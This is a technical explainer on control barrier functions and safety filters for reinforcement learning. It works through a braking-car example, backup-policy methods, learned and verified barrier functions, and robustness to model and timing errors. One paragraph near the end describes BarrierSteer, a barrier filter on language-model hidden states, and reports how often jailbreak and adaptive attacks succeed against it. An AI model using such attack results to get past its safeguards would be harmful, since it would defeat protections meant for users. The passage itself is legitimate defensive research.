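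Xiao and Belta recognise this conflict and suggest multiplying the functions in the chain by small constants, provided the starting state remains in the set. In their cruise-control simulation, a car travelling at 20 m/s starts 100 m behind a vehicle travelling at 13.9 m/s. The car must stay at least 10 m behind and can brake at no more than 0.4 g. With linear functions, a multiplier of 1 kept the required braking within the limit, and after 20 s the gap exceeded the minimum by less than a millimetre. With quadratic functions, the multiplier had to be much smaller. At 0.02 the brakes were strong enough, but after 20 s the car was still 13 m farther back than necessary. The simulated filter did not include the braking limit, so these runs show only that the limit held along the paths the car took. Other states in the same set could still require too much braking.

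A better function can recover the safe states that α₁d excludes. If the designer replaces α₁d with √(10d), the set becomes v ≤ √(10d), which is the same as d ≥ v²/10, and the braking required along its edge is exactly 5 m/s². The square root is not differentiable at d = 0, which complicates the proof there. But the designer must already know the formula for the stopping distance to choose this function, and could instead use h = d − v²/10 with the ordinary barrier condition.

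In some systems the relative degree changes from state to state. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the action's influence on the second derivative of h is proportional to one of the state variables, so it is zero when that variable is zero. No choice of functions in the chain makes that h a high-order CBF. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) relaxes the definition so that the action need not influence the highest derivative everywhere. In states where the action has no influence on that derivative, the system's own dynamics must still satisfy the condition.

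The relative degree can also differ between actions. A quadrotor's thrust appears in the second derivative of its altitude, but its rotation rate appears only in the third, because rotation first has to change the direction of the thrust. A high-order CBF for a ceiling therefore uses the thrust alone, even when tilting would avoid the ceiling better.

### Deriving the set or computing it on a grid

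To derive a safe set by hand, an engineer picks an emergency manoeuvre, solves the equations of motion for it and defines h as the margin that remains at the end. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking and the margin is d − v²/10. Xiao and Belta point out that the engineer may have to approximate the braking distance when the dynamics are nonlinear, and that action limits are hard to account for in systems with many state variables.

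Sum-of-squares programming automates part of the search for a polynomial h. It replaces the requirement that certain polynomials are never negative with a stronger one, that they are sums of squares, which a convex solver can check. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, the method scales poorly with the number of state variables and the degree of the polynomials, and it often returns safe sets much smaller than the largest possible one.

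Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest control-invariant set. It assigns each state x a value V(x), the smallest margin to failure that the system will have if it takes the best possible actions from now on. That set contains exactly the states with V(x) ≥ 0. For the car, the margin is the distance d and the best action is full braking, so V = d − v²/10, the same function we derived by hand.

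For systems without such a formula, a computer solves a partial differential equation for V on a grid of states. A simplified version in discrete time shows how this works. The computer first sets V at every grid point to the present margin and then repeats the update

V(x) ← min{margin(x), max over u of V(next state)}

until the values stop changing. The state at 5 m and 10 m/s starts with a value of 5. As the updates look further ahead, its value falls, because every action brings the car closer to the wall. It settles at −5, the number of metres by which the car is short of stopping distance.

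This method doesn't require guessing the best manoeuvre, but the number of values it has to compute grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, the car needs 10,000 values and a quadrotor with ten variables needs 10²⁰. Most of the quadrotor's values would be for states it never visits during its task. Fitting a barrier function to data avoids the grid, but someone then has to check that the fitted function is valid.

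### Sets defined by a backup policy

A backup policy lets a computer test whether a state is safe without first computing the whole safe set. The designer supplies a small base set known to be control-invariant, such as the states in which the car stands still in front of the wall. The computer simulates the backup policy from the current state for a fixed time, called the horizon. The state belongs to the safe set if the simulated path avoids failure and ends in the base set.

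This set is control-invariant because the backup policy keeps the system in it. After the system has followed the backup policy for a moment, the rest of the simulated path still leads safely to the base set, where the base controller can hold the system for as long as necessary. The corresponding function h is the smaller of two values, the smallest margin along the simulated path and the margin inside the base set at the end of the path.

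The backup policy and the horizon determine how much of the largest set the filter can use. For the car, full braking with a horizon of 2 s gives the set d ≥ v²/10 for speeds up to 10 m/s. A faster car would still be moving after 2 s, so the test rejects it however far it is from the wall. A horizon of 4 s raises the speed limit to 20 m/s. A backup policy that brakes at half strength reduces the set to d ≥ v²/5 and, with the 2 s horizon, lowers the speed limit to 5 m/s.

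The filter applies a barrier condition at each of many instants along the simulated path. Let d(t) be the distance that the car would have t seconds from now if it braked fully from this moment. If it instead executes an action u for a brief time δ before braking, it ends up faster than planned by (u + 5)δ. At the instant that was t seconds away, it will therefore be closer to the wall than planned by (u + 5)tδ. The predicted distance may fall no faster than αd(t), so

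(u + 5)t ≤ αd(t).

The condition now includes the action even though h was built from the distance alone, so the filter needs no high-order chain. At 14 m and 10 m/s with α = 1, the predicted distance after 1 s is 6.5 m, which limits u to 1.5 m/s². The tightest limit, −3 m/s², comes at 2 s, when the car would stop with 4 m left. The function d − v²/10 gave the same limit. Full braking makes the left-hand side zero at every instant, so it satisfies all the conditions whenever the simulated path is safe.

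A filter that relies on a backup policy must simulate the system at every step and compute how a small change in the current state would alter the predicted path. It checks the path at only a finite number of instants, so it also needs a safety margin to cover the time between them. For a complicated machine, the hardest part is finding a backup policy that recovers from many states. Engineers often use a linear controller designed for a single resting position, but it may recover from only a small part of the largest set of states that can be kept safe.

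### Enlarging the set during training

Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn a better backup policy while it explores. Their method, RLBUS, starts with several small base sets and a hand-designed controller for each, and adds a neural network as one more backup policy. At every step, the filter simulates all the backup policies from the current state and counts that state as safe if at least one of them leads to a base set without failure. The safe set is therefore the union of the individual policies' safe sets.

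The network can perform badly at first without endangering the system. If its simulated path fails, that path adds nothing to the safe set, but the hand-designed controllers still contribute their own paths. A hand-designed controller takes over smoothly from the network in a narrow band around each base set and has full control inside it, so a path that reaches a base set stays there. Rabiee and Safari prove that, however bad the network is, the executed action always respects the action limits and a system that starts in the combined set never leaves it. The proof requires h to keep a margin that grows with the time between checked instants, how fast the state can change and how steep the safety function is.

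The network learns from the simulated paths. Every step of a path receives the same reward, the value of h for that path, so the network learns to reach a base set with as much margin as possible. The training data also includes the paths of the hand-designed controllers, which the filter has already computed. Because the paths are simulated, the network's failures happen inside the dynamics model, not on the real system. Training can therefore proceed without violations, but this guarantee depends on an accurate model.

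RLBUS updates the network only between episodes. An update can make the network worse and shrink its part of the safe set, so each new episode has to start in a state in the current set. The set always includes the states that the hand-designed controllers can recover from.

Rabiee and Safari tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum whose state was its angle from upright and its rotation speed. In the simulation's units, the motor's torque limit was 1.5, and gravity exerted a torque of 1 when the pendulum was horizontal. The pendulum had to stay within about 151 degrees of upright and below a rotation speed of 2. One base set surrounded the upright position and another a horizontal position. The task rewarded the agent for holding the pendulum at 0.8 radians, or 46 degrees, which lay outside the sets that the two hand-designed controllers provided.

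The researchers trained the task policy with soft actor-critic in three ways. Without a filter, it violated the limits several times. With a filter based on the two hand-designed controllers, it never violated them but could not reach the target. With RLBUS, it also stayed within the limits, and after 100 episodes the safe set had grown to include the target, so the agent earned higher rewards than with the fixed filter. The task policy also guided this growth, because the network practised recovering from states the policy visited as it tried to reach the target.

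The pendulum has only two state variables, so Rabiee and Safari could compute the reference set with a Hamilton–Jacobi solver. An engineer with the same model could have done the same and built the filter from that larger set at the start. The experiment shows that a safe set can grow during training without violations, but not how well the method works on machines with too many state variables for a grid-based solver. Rabiee and Safari did reduce one part of the computation that matters for such machines. To compute the effect of a small change in the state, their method uses 2n differential equations for n state variables, while the usual method uses n + n². For a system with ten variables, this is 20 equations instead of 110.

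### Training the backup policy first

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* applies a backup-based filter to a system with ten state variables. Its method, PS2-RL, trains the backup policy before the agent starts to learn the task. The base set is a small ellipsoid around a steady condition, such as hovering, and a linear controller provably keeps the system inside this ellipsoid. Outside it, a neural network has to bring the system back.

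The network earns a reward of βᴺ if it reaches the base set after N steps without failure, where β is slightly less than 1, and nothing if it fails. It therefore learns first to arrive safely and then to arrive quickly. Quick arrival matters because the filter looks ahead only as far as its horizon. Each training attempt ends when the system enters the base set or fails, and because failures are part of the training, it should be done in a simulator. After this training, the designers freeze the network as the backup policy, and the task policy learns behind a filter whose safe set no longer changes. The designers don't have to prove that the network always succeeds, because the filter checks the network's simulated path from each state the system visits.

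The simpler of the two experiments used a vehicle model whose state consisted of sideways position, speed and heading. The vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the lane's centre and 60 degrees of the lane's direction, while the task rewarded it for following a curve that swung 2.5 m to each side. With a horizon of 1 s, a hand-designed backup policy recovered from 23% of the states tested outside the base set, and the learned policy recovered from 33%. The learned policy could also recover from over 99% of the states that the hand-designed one could.

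The larger set let the vehicle follow the curve more closely. The typical sideways error was 0.53 m with the learned backup policy, compared with 0.97 m with the hand-designed policy and 1.75 m with a CBF filter built by sum-of-squares programming. Because the curve left the lane, even a vehicle that followed it perfectly inside the lane and waited at the edge would have an error of about 0.35 m. All three filters kept the vehicle within its limits in all 10,000 test episodes from ten training runs.

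With only three variables, a Hamilton–Jacobi solver can compute the largest set of states that can be kept safe, which gives a benchmark for the learned set. At 5 m/s and with a longer horizon, the learned set covered 98.18% of the largest one. This is strong evidence that a learned backup policy can keep the vehicle safe from nearly every state where any policy could, at least for a simple vehicle at one speed.

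In the harder experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 m under a ceiling that cut off the top half-metre. The state was position, velocity and orientation, and the actions were thrust and three rotation rates. The horizon was 2 s. In a sample of states relevant to the manoeuvre, a hand-designed backup policy could recover from 60% and the learned one from 84%. Among states close to the ceiling, the figures were 35.5% and 69.3%. The typical position error fell from 1.34 m with the hand-designed policy to 0.59 m with the learned one, and again no test episode broke the limit.

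A high-order CBF also kept the quadrotor below the ceiling in every test, but its position error was 3.71 m, more than the diameter of the loop. That filter could adjust only the thrust, while the backup-based filter could also rotate the quadrotor, so the difference comes from the extra actions as well as the larger set. The two backup policies can be compared more directly, because both filters used the same actions and base set.

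Grid methods cannot compute the largest safe set for the quadrotor, so nobody knows how much of it the learned policy covers. The 84% refers to states near the paths of an unfiltered policy that had learned to fly the loop. Those are the states that matter for this task, but a different manoeuvre might need another round of backup training.

The filter needed little computation for each decision. The quadrotor's quadratic program (QP) had 110 inequalities, most of them from 101 instants along the simulated path, and each decision took 0.62 ms. With a wall added on either side, the QP had 312 inequalities and a decision took 0.82 ms. These times were measured on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor that a small quadrotor could not carry. Training took about 40 minutes for the backup policy and about 13 hours for the task policy.

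PS2-RL requires a known, deterministic model, and its designers have not tested it on hardware. Unlike RLBUS, it gives the task policy a large safe set from the start, which avoids an early period when the target may be out of reach. RLBUS suits tasks whose required states are not known in advance, because its safe set grows where the task policy tries to go.

### Harms outside the measured state

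All these methods protect only against failures that the designer has written as a function of the state. The quadrotor's safe set had a ceiling but no floor, so a state below the ground counted as safe. In that experiment, 100% safety means that the quadrotor never crossed the ceiling. The designer can easily add a floor, because altitude is already part of the state.

Other harms depend on things the state leaves out. If a child steps between the car and the wall, d and v stay the same, so the filter permits the same actions. The designer would need a sensor that detects the child, variables for the child's position and speed, and an assumption about how fast children can move. Even then, safety would depend on how well the sensor detects the child. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* leaves limits based on perception to future work.

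Whether a state is safe can depend on what happened earlier. After a dozen emergency stops, the brakes may be too hot to deliver 5 m/s², so the state at 14 m and 10 m/s, which is safe with cool brakes, may be unsafe. Adding the brake temperature to the state solves this, but on a grid with 100 points per variable it makes the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation 100 times larger.

Some harms cannot be measured before the agent acts, so the filter cannot check for them. A car that always stops 10 cm from the wall stays within its safe set but may still terrify its passenger. The passenger could rate the ride afterwards, and the agent could learn from the rating as part of its reward, but the filter needs a number before the car moves.

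## Barrier functions learned from data

A machine with ten state variables may have no known formula for h, and a grid of h's values would be too large for any computer to store. In their survey *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) give two reasons for learning h from data instead. A function that captures the intended notion of safety is hard to write by hand, and designers rarely know in advance how large the safe set could be. The learned h is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and returns one number. This approach needs no grid and, unlike sum-of-squares programming, does not require polynomial dynamics. If the network's activation functions are smooth, a computer can calculate ∇h(x) at any state, so the filter's QP works as before.

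### The training losses

A network with random weights is not a CBF. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly h violates the requirements at a collection of sampled states. Let q(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + αh(x), the surplus by which an action satisfies the barrier condition. A typical loss has three terms:

w₁ Σ_safe max(0, m₁ − h(x)) + w₂ Σ_unsafe max(0, h(x) + m₂) + w₃ Σ_safe max(0, m₃ − q(x, u))

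The first term is zero when h is at least m₁ at every safe sample, the second when h is at most −m₂ at every unsafe sample, and the third when the surplus is at least m₃ at every safe sample. The margins m₁, m₂ and m₃ are small positive numbers, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of each term.

Without the third term, the network would only classify states as safe or unsafe. Suppose it learned h = d for the car, with every state short of the wall labelled safe. Apart from the margins, the first two terms would be zero. But with α = 1, no action satisfies the barrier condition when the car is 14 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, so the third term would be large. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) criticise an earlier method for separating safe from unsafe samples without ensuring that any action could keep the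 system on the safe side.

The labels also matter, because the car at 14 m and 20 m/s has not crashed but will. No function can be positive there, negative beyond the wall and satisfy the barrier condition throughout its safe set, because the invariance proof would then imply that the car never hits the wall. With dense samples, the loss therefore never reaches zero, but with sparse ones the violation can fall between samples, and training appears to succeed.

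The third term also needs an action. Robey and colleagues use the action that an expert took in the sampled state. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) use the available action that gives the largest surplus. They first train the network to separate safe from unsafe states and then phase in the barrier condition, with an extra penalty on the unsafe samples where h is highest. They describe this process as somewhat heuristic.

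### Learning from demonstrations

The expert can be a human driver or an existing controller. Robey and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known and that the expert's recorded states and actions are safe. They need no recordings of failures. They take all states within a distance r of a recorded one, surround this region with a thin shell, and treat points sampled from the shell as unsafe, whether or not they are. If h is negative throughout the shell, the learned safe set cannot extend past the region covered by the expert's data.

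Training checks only the samples, so the proof has to cover the states between them. It uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. If the surplus is at least m₃ at a sample and changes by at most L_q per unit, then at any state within r of that sample it is at least m₃ − L_q r. The barrier condition therefore holds throughout the region if every state lies within r of a sample and

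r ≤ m₃/L_q.

The same argument makes h negative throughout the shell if every point there is less than m₂/L_h from a sample, where L_h bounds how fast h changes with distance. Because h needs a distance of at least (m₁ + m₂)/L_h to fall from m₁ to −m₂, Robey and colleagues drop the requirement h ≥ m₁ at recorded states closer than that to a shell sample.

Suppose training on the car produced h = d − v²/8, which corresponds to braking at only 4 m/s². At 14 m and 10 m/s, h is 1.5. If the expert brakes at 5 m/s² there, h rises at 2.5 m/s, so with α = 1 the surplus, ḣ + αh, is 4. If a metre and a metre per second each count as one unit, the surplus changes by at most about 2.8 per unit nearby, so this sample is enough to show that the barrier condition holds at every state within about 1.4 units. If the expert brakes at 4 m/s², the surplus is only 1.5 and the sample covers about 0.5 units. Robey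 and colleagues therefore advise experts to demonstrate how to move away from danger, so that fewer samples are needed to cover the same region.

The number of samples grows in proportion to (width of the region/r)ⁿ for n state variables. Halving the spacing r takes 4 times as many samples for the car, which has two state variables, and 64 times as many for a system with six. Grids have the same problem, but demonstrations help by restricting the region to states that matter for the task.

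Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions on a system with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, that both had to stay at or below 1. The expert circled the origin at a distance of about 0.3, with extra runs towards the circle from inside and outside it. The learned function was a weighted sum of 200 randomly chosen cosine waves, and every sample met its condition. However, they used the steepness of the function at each sample as the local Lipschitz bound, while a strict proof needs the greatest steepness anywhere within r of that sample.

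The learned safe set was a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.40, a tiny part of the permitted region. An agent using this filter could circle the origin but never cross it, although the origin is safe. As a partial remedy, Robey and colleagues propose that the designer need not label an area unsafe if every path from it to a failure passes through the learned set, because the filter will act once the system enters that set. This would let the agent use the middle of the ring, but not the states outside it.

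Robey and colleagues' second example had two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart, with six state variables between them. One set of demonstrations came from 400 runs of a controller that already used a hand-derived CBF, and another came from people steering the aircraft in a browser game. A neural network trained on either set kept the aircraft far enough apart in every test, and every test started them on a collision course. The hand-derived function let them pass closer together. The researchers did not report checking the sampling conditions, so the test flights are the only evidence here. Sampling was the only general method they knew of at the time for bounding how fast a neural network's gradient changes.

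### Evidence from beyond the edge

The boundary of the safe set is easiest to fit with examples from both sides. But on a real machine, a state outside the set either is a failure or leads to one, so the agent must not go there to collect examples. Luo and Ma (2021) observe in *Learning Barrier Certificates* that many safe reinforcement-learning algorithms learn their limits by comparing safe trajectories with unsafe ones, and so cannot avoid violations during training.

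A designer can get around this only by assuming something about the unvisited states. Robey and colleagues assume that everything beyond the data is unsafe, which restricts where the agent can go. A simulator can supply any number of harmless crashes, but they are useful only if real crashes happen in the same circumstances. With a dynamics model, the designer can use data from safe states to predict what happens in dangerous ones. The car can measure its braking 500 m from the wall and calculate the boundary of the safe states without approaching it, provided that the brakes work equally well everywhere. If the last 20 m of road are wet, braking on the dry part will not reveal it. Guerrier and colleagues similarly conclude that the strength of a guarantee depends directly on the quality of the model behind it.

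### Learning the certificate during exploration

Luo and Ma use a learned model to expand the safe region while the agent trains. Their algorithm, CRABS, starts without a dynamics model or any earlier data. The designer specifies which states are failures and supplies an initial policy that is safe from the starting state, even if it earns almost no reward. For the car that starts 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, full braking would be sufficient because it stops the car 20 m short of the wall, even though it is useless for the task.

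CRABS learns a barrier certificate, which differs from a CBF in that it applies to one particular policy. The certificate h must be non-negative at the starting state and negative at every failure. In addition, from any state with h ≥ 0, the policy's action must lead to another state with h ≥ 0, for every next state that the learned model considers possible. Luo and Ma build the first two requirements into the formula

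h(s) = 1 − ln(1 + e^(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s),

where s₀ is the starting state and f is a neural network. The designer writes B by hand so that it is close to 0 in typical permitted states, including s₀, and above 1 at every failure. At the start, h is about 1 − ln 2 = 0.31. At a failure, B alone makes h negative. Both facts hold for any network weights, so training only has to enforce the requirement about the next state.

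The algorithm searches the states with h ≥ 0 for the worst violations, meaning the states from which the model predicts the lowest next value of h, and then adjusts the network to remove them. It keeps many candidate states at once and moves them partly at random, because separate searches that only follow the gradient tend to end at the same state.

Each round of CRABS has four steps:

1. The agent collects data with a noisy version of its policy. It samples several actions and executes one that the model predicts will keep h ≥ 0. If none qualifies, it uses the policy's action without noise.
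2. The algorithm refits the dynamics model to all the data so far.
3. It retrains the certificate, with a penalty for excluding states that the previous certificate included.
4. It improves the policy's reward while requiring that the certificate still hold.

As the model becomes more accurate, it considers fewer next states possible, so the certificate can cover more of the state space.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks. Two used a pendulum, described by two state variables, that had to stay within about 86 degrees of upright. In one, the agent earned the most reward by holding the pendulum upright. In the other, it earned the most by holding the pendulum at a tilt of about 24 degrees, the largest at which it could stay balanced. The remaining two tasks used a cart that balances a pole, described by four state variables. In one, the agent had to move the cart far to one side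 while keeping the pole within about 11 degrees of upright. In the other, it had to swing the pole as far as possible without exceeding 86 degrees. The best policy ran close to a limit in every task except the upright one.

CRABS had no violations in four training runs on each task. Luo and Ma report that the four algorithms they compared it with typically had hundreds of violations before reaching decent rewards, and at least 80 even on the simple pendulum. Two of those algorithms also had 40,000 steps of earlier data, including unsafe trajectories that Luo and Ma did not count. CRABS earned reasonable rewards on every task, but soft actor-critic, which had no safety mechanism, earned the most on both cart tasks. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a function they wrote by hand, the agent had many violations and earned little. Their function excluded the failures but did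 not ensure that the policy could stay inside its set.

Sixteen runs without a violation are encouraging, but if every run had the same chance of one, that chance could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). The formal argument assumes that the true next state is always in the model's set of possible next states. In CRABS, this set contains only each neural network's average prediction, and the true state will almost never match one of these exactly. Luo and Ma acknowledge that this is a heuristic. They tested only small systems because an accurate model of a larger one needs much more data.

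### Verifying a learned function

A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. To prove that a trained network is a CBF, a verifier must establish two facts:

- At every state in the constraint set, either h(x) < 0 or some available action gives a surplus of at least zero.
- At every failure state, h(x) < 0.

One way to do this is sampling with Lipschitz bounds, which requires the number of samples already described. Another is to use a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The verifier gives it the formula "this state violates one of the two requirements". If the solver proves that no such state exists, the network is a valid CBF for the modelled dynamics. This is slow because the solver has to handle every nonlinear function in the network. In Vertovec and colleagues' tests, a solver called dReal took 635 seconds on one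 network with two hidden layers of 64 units and 1,820 seconds on another. It ran out of time on two further problems.

Vertovec and colleagues instead use bound propagation, which checks a whole region of states at once. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. For each region, they calculate linear upper and lower bounds on the output of every network layer and use these to bound h and its gradient. Combining the results with bounds on the dynamics gives bounds on the surplus. If the lower bound is non-negative throughout a region, every state in it passes. If the bounds prove a violation, the network is not a CBF, and the designer can add the violating states to the training data. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the region and checks each part.

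A simpler version with constant bounds shows why splitting helps. For the car with h = d − v²/8, α = 1 and full braking, the surplus is v/4 + d − v²/8. Consider the region between 14 and 15 m from the wall, with speeds from 0 to 11 m/s. Bounding each term separately over this region gives a lower bound of 0 + 14 − 15.1 = −1.1, which doesn't show whether the surplus is ever negative. Splitting the region at 5.5 m/s gives lower bounds of 10.2 for the slower half and 0.25 for the faster half, so the surplus is positive in every state.

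Bound propagation took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on the two networks that dReal could verify. It also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, on a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card. The hardest problem took 36 minutes and about three million regions. These results make verification practical for small systems, but the number of regions can grow steeply with the number of state variables. Vertovec and colleagues did not compare their method with verifiers for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, because their networks used a smooth activation function.

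### Filtering with an unverified function

A designer can still build a filter from an unverified function, because the invariance proof needs the barrier condition to hold only along the system's path. If the filter applies an action that satisfies the condition at every moment of a run, h stays non-negative on that run, even if the network violates the condition elsewhere.

Two dangers remain. First, the learned safe set may contain failures. This is easier to rule out because it involves neither the gradient of h nor the dynamics, and Luo and Ma's formula rules it out by construction. Second, the system may reach a state where no available action satisfies the condition. The filter can detect this, but perhaps too late. If the network had learned h = d, then for a car travelling at 20 m/s with α = 1, the filter would first detect the problem 20 m from the wall, although the car needs 40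 m to stop.

Random tests can understate the second danger. Vertovec and colleagues needed their finest regions where h or the surplus was close to zero, so a small error in the network matters most in those states. They may be a small share of a random sample, but an agent that earns its reward near the edge of the safe set will visit them often.

Researchers also apply barrier methods to text from language models, as in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026). *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned classifier as h. Its input is the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes for each word or word fragment. Tran and colleagues train the classifier on hidden states from safe and unsafe responses, without a loss for the barrier condition. Their filter can move the hidden state in any direction by any amount, so a single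 barrier condition has a solution wherever the gradient of h is not zero. The nearest-action formula therefore still applies, and so does a local form of the invariance result that relies on a one-step approximation of how the hidden state changes. However, whether h ≥ 0 means the text is harmless depends on the classifier, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they have no worst-case guarantee for the text itself. On the model Ministral-8B, the filter cut the average success rate of nine kinds of attack from 51% to 0.8%. Against an attack that adapts to the defence, the rate fell from 74% to 20% on that model, but only from 70% to 53% on Gemma-2-9B.

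## How model errors, time steps and sensor errors weaken the guarantee

Even a fully verified barrier function is valid only for the dynamics model that the verifier used. The filter also multiplies ∇h by a model's f and g, so any error in them enters the barrier condition directly.

Write f̂ and ĝ for the modelled functions, and f and g for the real ones. Under an action u, the real dh/dt equals the modelled one plus an error

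Δ(x, u) = ∇h(x)·[f(x) − f̂(x)] + ∇h(x)·[g(x) − ĝ(x)]u.

The gradient of h determines which errors matter. An error in modelling the car's sideways drift does no harm here, because h = d − v²/10 depends only on distance and speed. But an unmodelled slope that adds 0.5 m/s² to the acceleration lowers dh/dt by 1 m/s at a speed of 10 m/s, and by 2 m/s at 20 m/s, because h changes more steeply with speed when the car is fast.

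### A larger set that the system still keeps

Suppose the error never lowers dh/dt by more than some number D. The filter enforces the barrier condition for the model, so the real system satisfies only

dh/dt ≥ −αh − D.

Let k = h + D/α. The right-hand side is then −αk, and since k differs from h by a constant, dk/dt ≥ −αk. This is the original barrier condition with k in place of h, so k stays non-negative if it starts that way. The system may leave the safe set, but it never leaves the larger set

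h ≥ −D/α.

A model error has the same effect on the guarantee as slack. The QP's solution includes the amount of slack used, but nothing in the calculation shows that the model is wrong.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018) generalize this kind of guarantee in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. They consider a disturbance w added to the action u, so the machine receives u + w. A safe set is input-to-state safe if the system always stays within a slightly larger set, and the extra margin shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. When the rate α is constant, their result is the D/α bound, where D is a function of the largest disturbance. They cite experiments in which small sensing errors took robots out of narrow lanes and delays caused flying robots to collide. Engineers usually added a buffer in such cases but could not calculate how large it should be.

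D can be infinite even when the disturbance is small. In one of Kolathaya and Ames's examples, a single state variable x must stay at or below 2 and follows dx/dt = −x + x²u. With no action and no disturbance, x shrinks towards zero, so the system stays safe. But if x starts at 2 and a constant disturbance of 1 acts on the system, x initially rises at a rate of 2 and then grows without limit. This happens because the disturbance's effect on h is proportional to x², which has no upper bound. Kolathaya and Ames add an action of −x², which counteracts the disturbance most strongly where its effect is largest. With that action, x never exceeds 2.25.

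### The car with worn brakes

Suppose the brakes have worn and deliver only 80% of the commanded deceleration, so full braking gives 4 m/s² instead of 5. The car is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, on the edge of the modelled safe set. The filter commands full braking, which should hold h at zero. Instead, h starts falling at 2 m/s, and the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s (√(10² − 2 × 4 × 10) = √20 ≈ 4.5).

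At speeds up to 10 m/s the error is at most D = 2 m/s, so with α = 1 the bound would be h ≥ −2 m. At the wall, where d = 0, this allows an impact speed of up to √20, or about 4.5 m/s. The larger set therefore includes crashes, and designers should check that such a set lies inside the constraint set before relying on it.

The bound also agrees with the crash partly by luck. If the wall were only a painted line, the car would stop 2.5 m beyond it (h = −2.5). The D/α result assumes that the filter can still enforce its condition when h is negative, but this car has no spare braking capacity to do so.

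The same assumption matters when choosing α. For the car with worn brakes, a larger α makes the crash worse, even though the formula implies less damage because D/α is smaller. If the car starts 14 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the policy always proposes coasting, it hits the wall at about 2.3 m/s with α = 1 and at about 4 m/s with α = 5. The larger α delays braking until the weakened brakes have little room left.

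### Drift, actuators and the barrier function itself

An error in the drift f, such as a wrong slope, changes dh/dt by the same amount whatever action the agent takes. The effect of an error in g grows with the size of the action. At 14 m and 10 m/s, for example, the filter commands −3 m/s² but the worn brakes deliver only −2.4 m/s², so h falls at 5.2 m/s instead of 4 m/s. This effect is zero when the car coasts and small when it brakes gently, so data from gentle driving reveal little about a fault that matters in an emergency stop.

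Worn brakes deliver less deceleration than the filter commands, and they also lower the maximum deceleration available. If the engineer knows that the brakes deliver 80%, the filter can correct for the first problem by commanding −3.75 m/s² to obtain −3. But no command produces more than 4 m/s² of braking, so the engineer also has to switch to the smaller set d ≥ v²/8, as for the car on wet patches. With h = d − v²/8, the barrier condition becomes u ≤ 4(αh/v − 1), where u now means the acceleration that the car achieves. At 14 m and 10 m/s, the filter now requires −3.4 m/s², compared with −3 under the original condition.

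An error in h can also come from a wrong map. If the wall is 1 m closer than the map shows, the filter may keep its own h positive and still let the car hit the wall. The error shifts the edge of the safe set by the full metre, and no choice of α reduces that shift. Subtracting 1 m from h corrects it. A learned h that overestimates the true margin by at most 1 m needs the same correction. The network's gradient causes no separate problem as long as the filter differentiates the same function it enforces.

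### Subtracting the worst case in advance

A designer who knows D can demand that much more from the start:

L_f̂ h(x) + L_ĝ h(x)u ≥ −αh(x) + D.

The model error can lower dh/dt by at most D, so the real dh/dt is still at least −αh and the system stays in the original safe set. If a slope adds at most 0.5 m/s² of acceleration, D is 1 m/s at a speed of 10 m/s, and the acceleration limit at a distance of 14 m changes from −3 to −3.5 m/s².

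This works only if the extra action is available. On the edge of the set at 10 m/s, the robust condition requires braking at 5.5 m/s², but the brakes can supply only 5 m/s². The designer again has to shrink the set, here to d ≥ v²/9, because cancelling the slope uses 0.5 m/s² of the available braking.

The margin can vary with the state. A disturbance of size w on the action can lower dh/dt by at most ‖L_g h‖w, so a small margin is enough where the action barely affects h. Kolathaya and Ames replace D with ε‖L_g h‖², where the designer chooses ε. Completing the square shows that ε‖L_g h‖² − ‖L_g h‖w is never below −w²/(4ε), so the system keeps h ≥ −w²/(4εα). The filter can run without an estimate of w, but even when w is tiny, the formula only guarantees that the system stays in a set larger than h ≥ 0.

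*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) closes that gap with a second term, using the margin γ₁‖L_g h‖ + γ₂‖L_g h‖². The system stays in the original set under disturbances up to γ₁, because the linear term cancels them completely. Under a larger disturbance of size w, the system keeps h ≥ −(w − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α), so safety degrades gradually. For the car, where ‖L_g h‖ = v/5, the linear term with γ₁ = 0.5 makes the filter require 0.5 m/s² more braking in every state.

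Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that any CBF can support such a margin if the actions have no limits. The car's actions are limited, as are those of most machines. For such machines, they recommend starting with small values of γ₁ and γ₂ and raising them until the margin is sufficient or the actuators reach their limits. Values that are too large also make the filter needlessly cautious in good conditions, since a filter that guards against a steep slope also brakes early on a flat road. An exploring agent can reduce this excess caution by estimating the error from its own data.

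### Holding an action between updates

The invariance proof requires the filter to run continuously, but most implementations hold each action constant until the next update (a zero-order hold).

When the car is 14 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, with α = 1, the correct action is −3 m/s². If the car holds that action for 0.5 s, h falls from 4 m to 2.15 m, below the 2.43 m that the exponential bound guarantees, and the correct action is now −3.7 m/s². If the car keeps holding −3 m/s², h reaches zero about 1.2 s from the start, and the car hits the wall at 4 m/s after 2 s.

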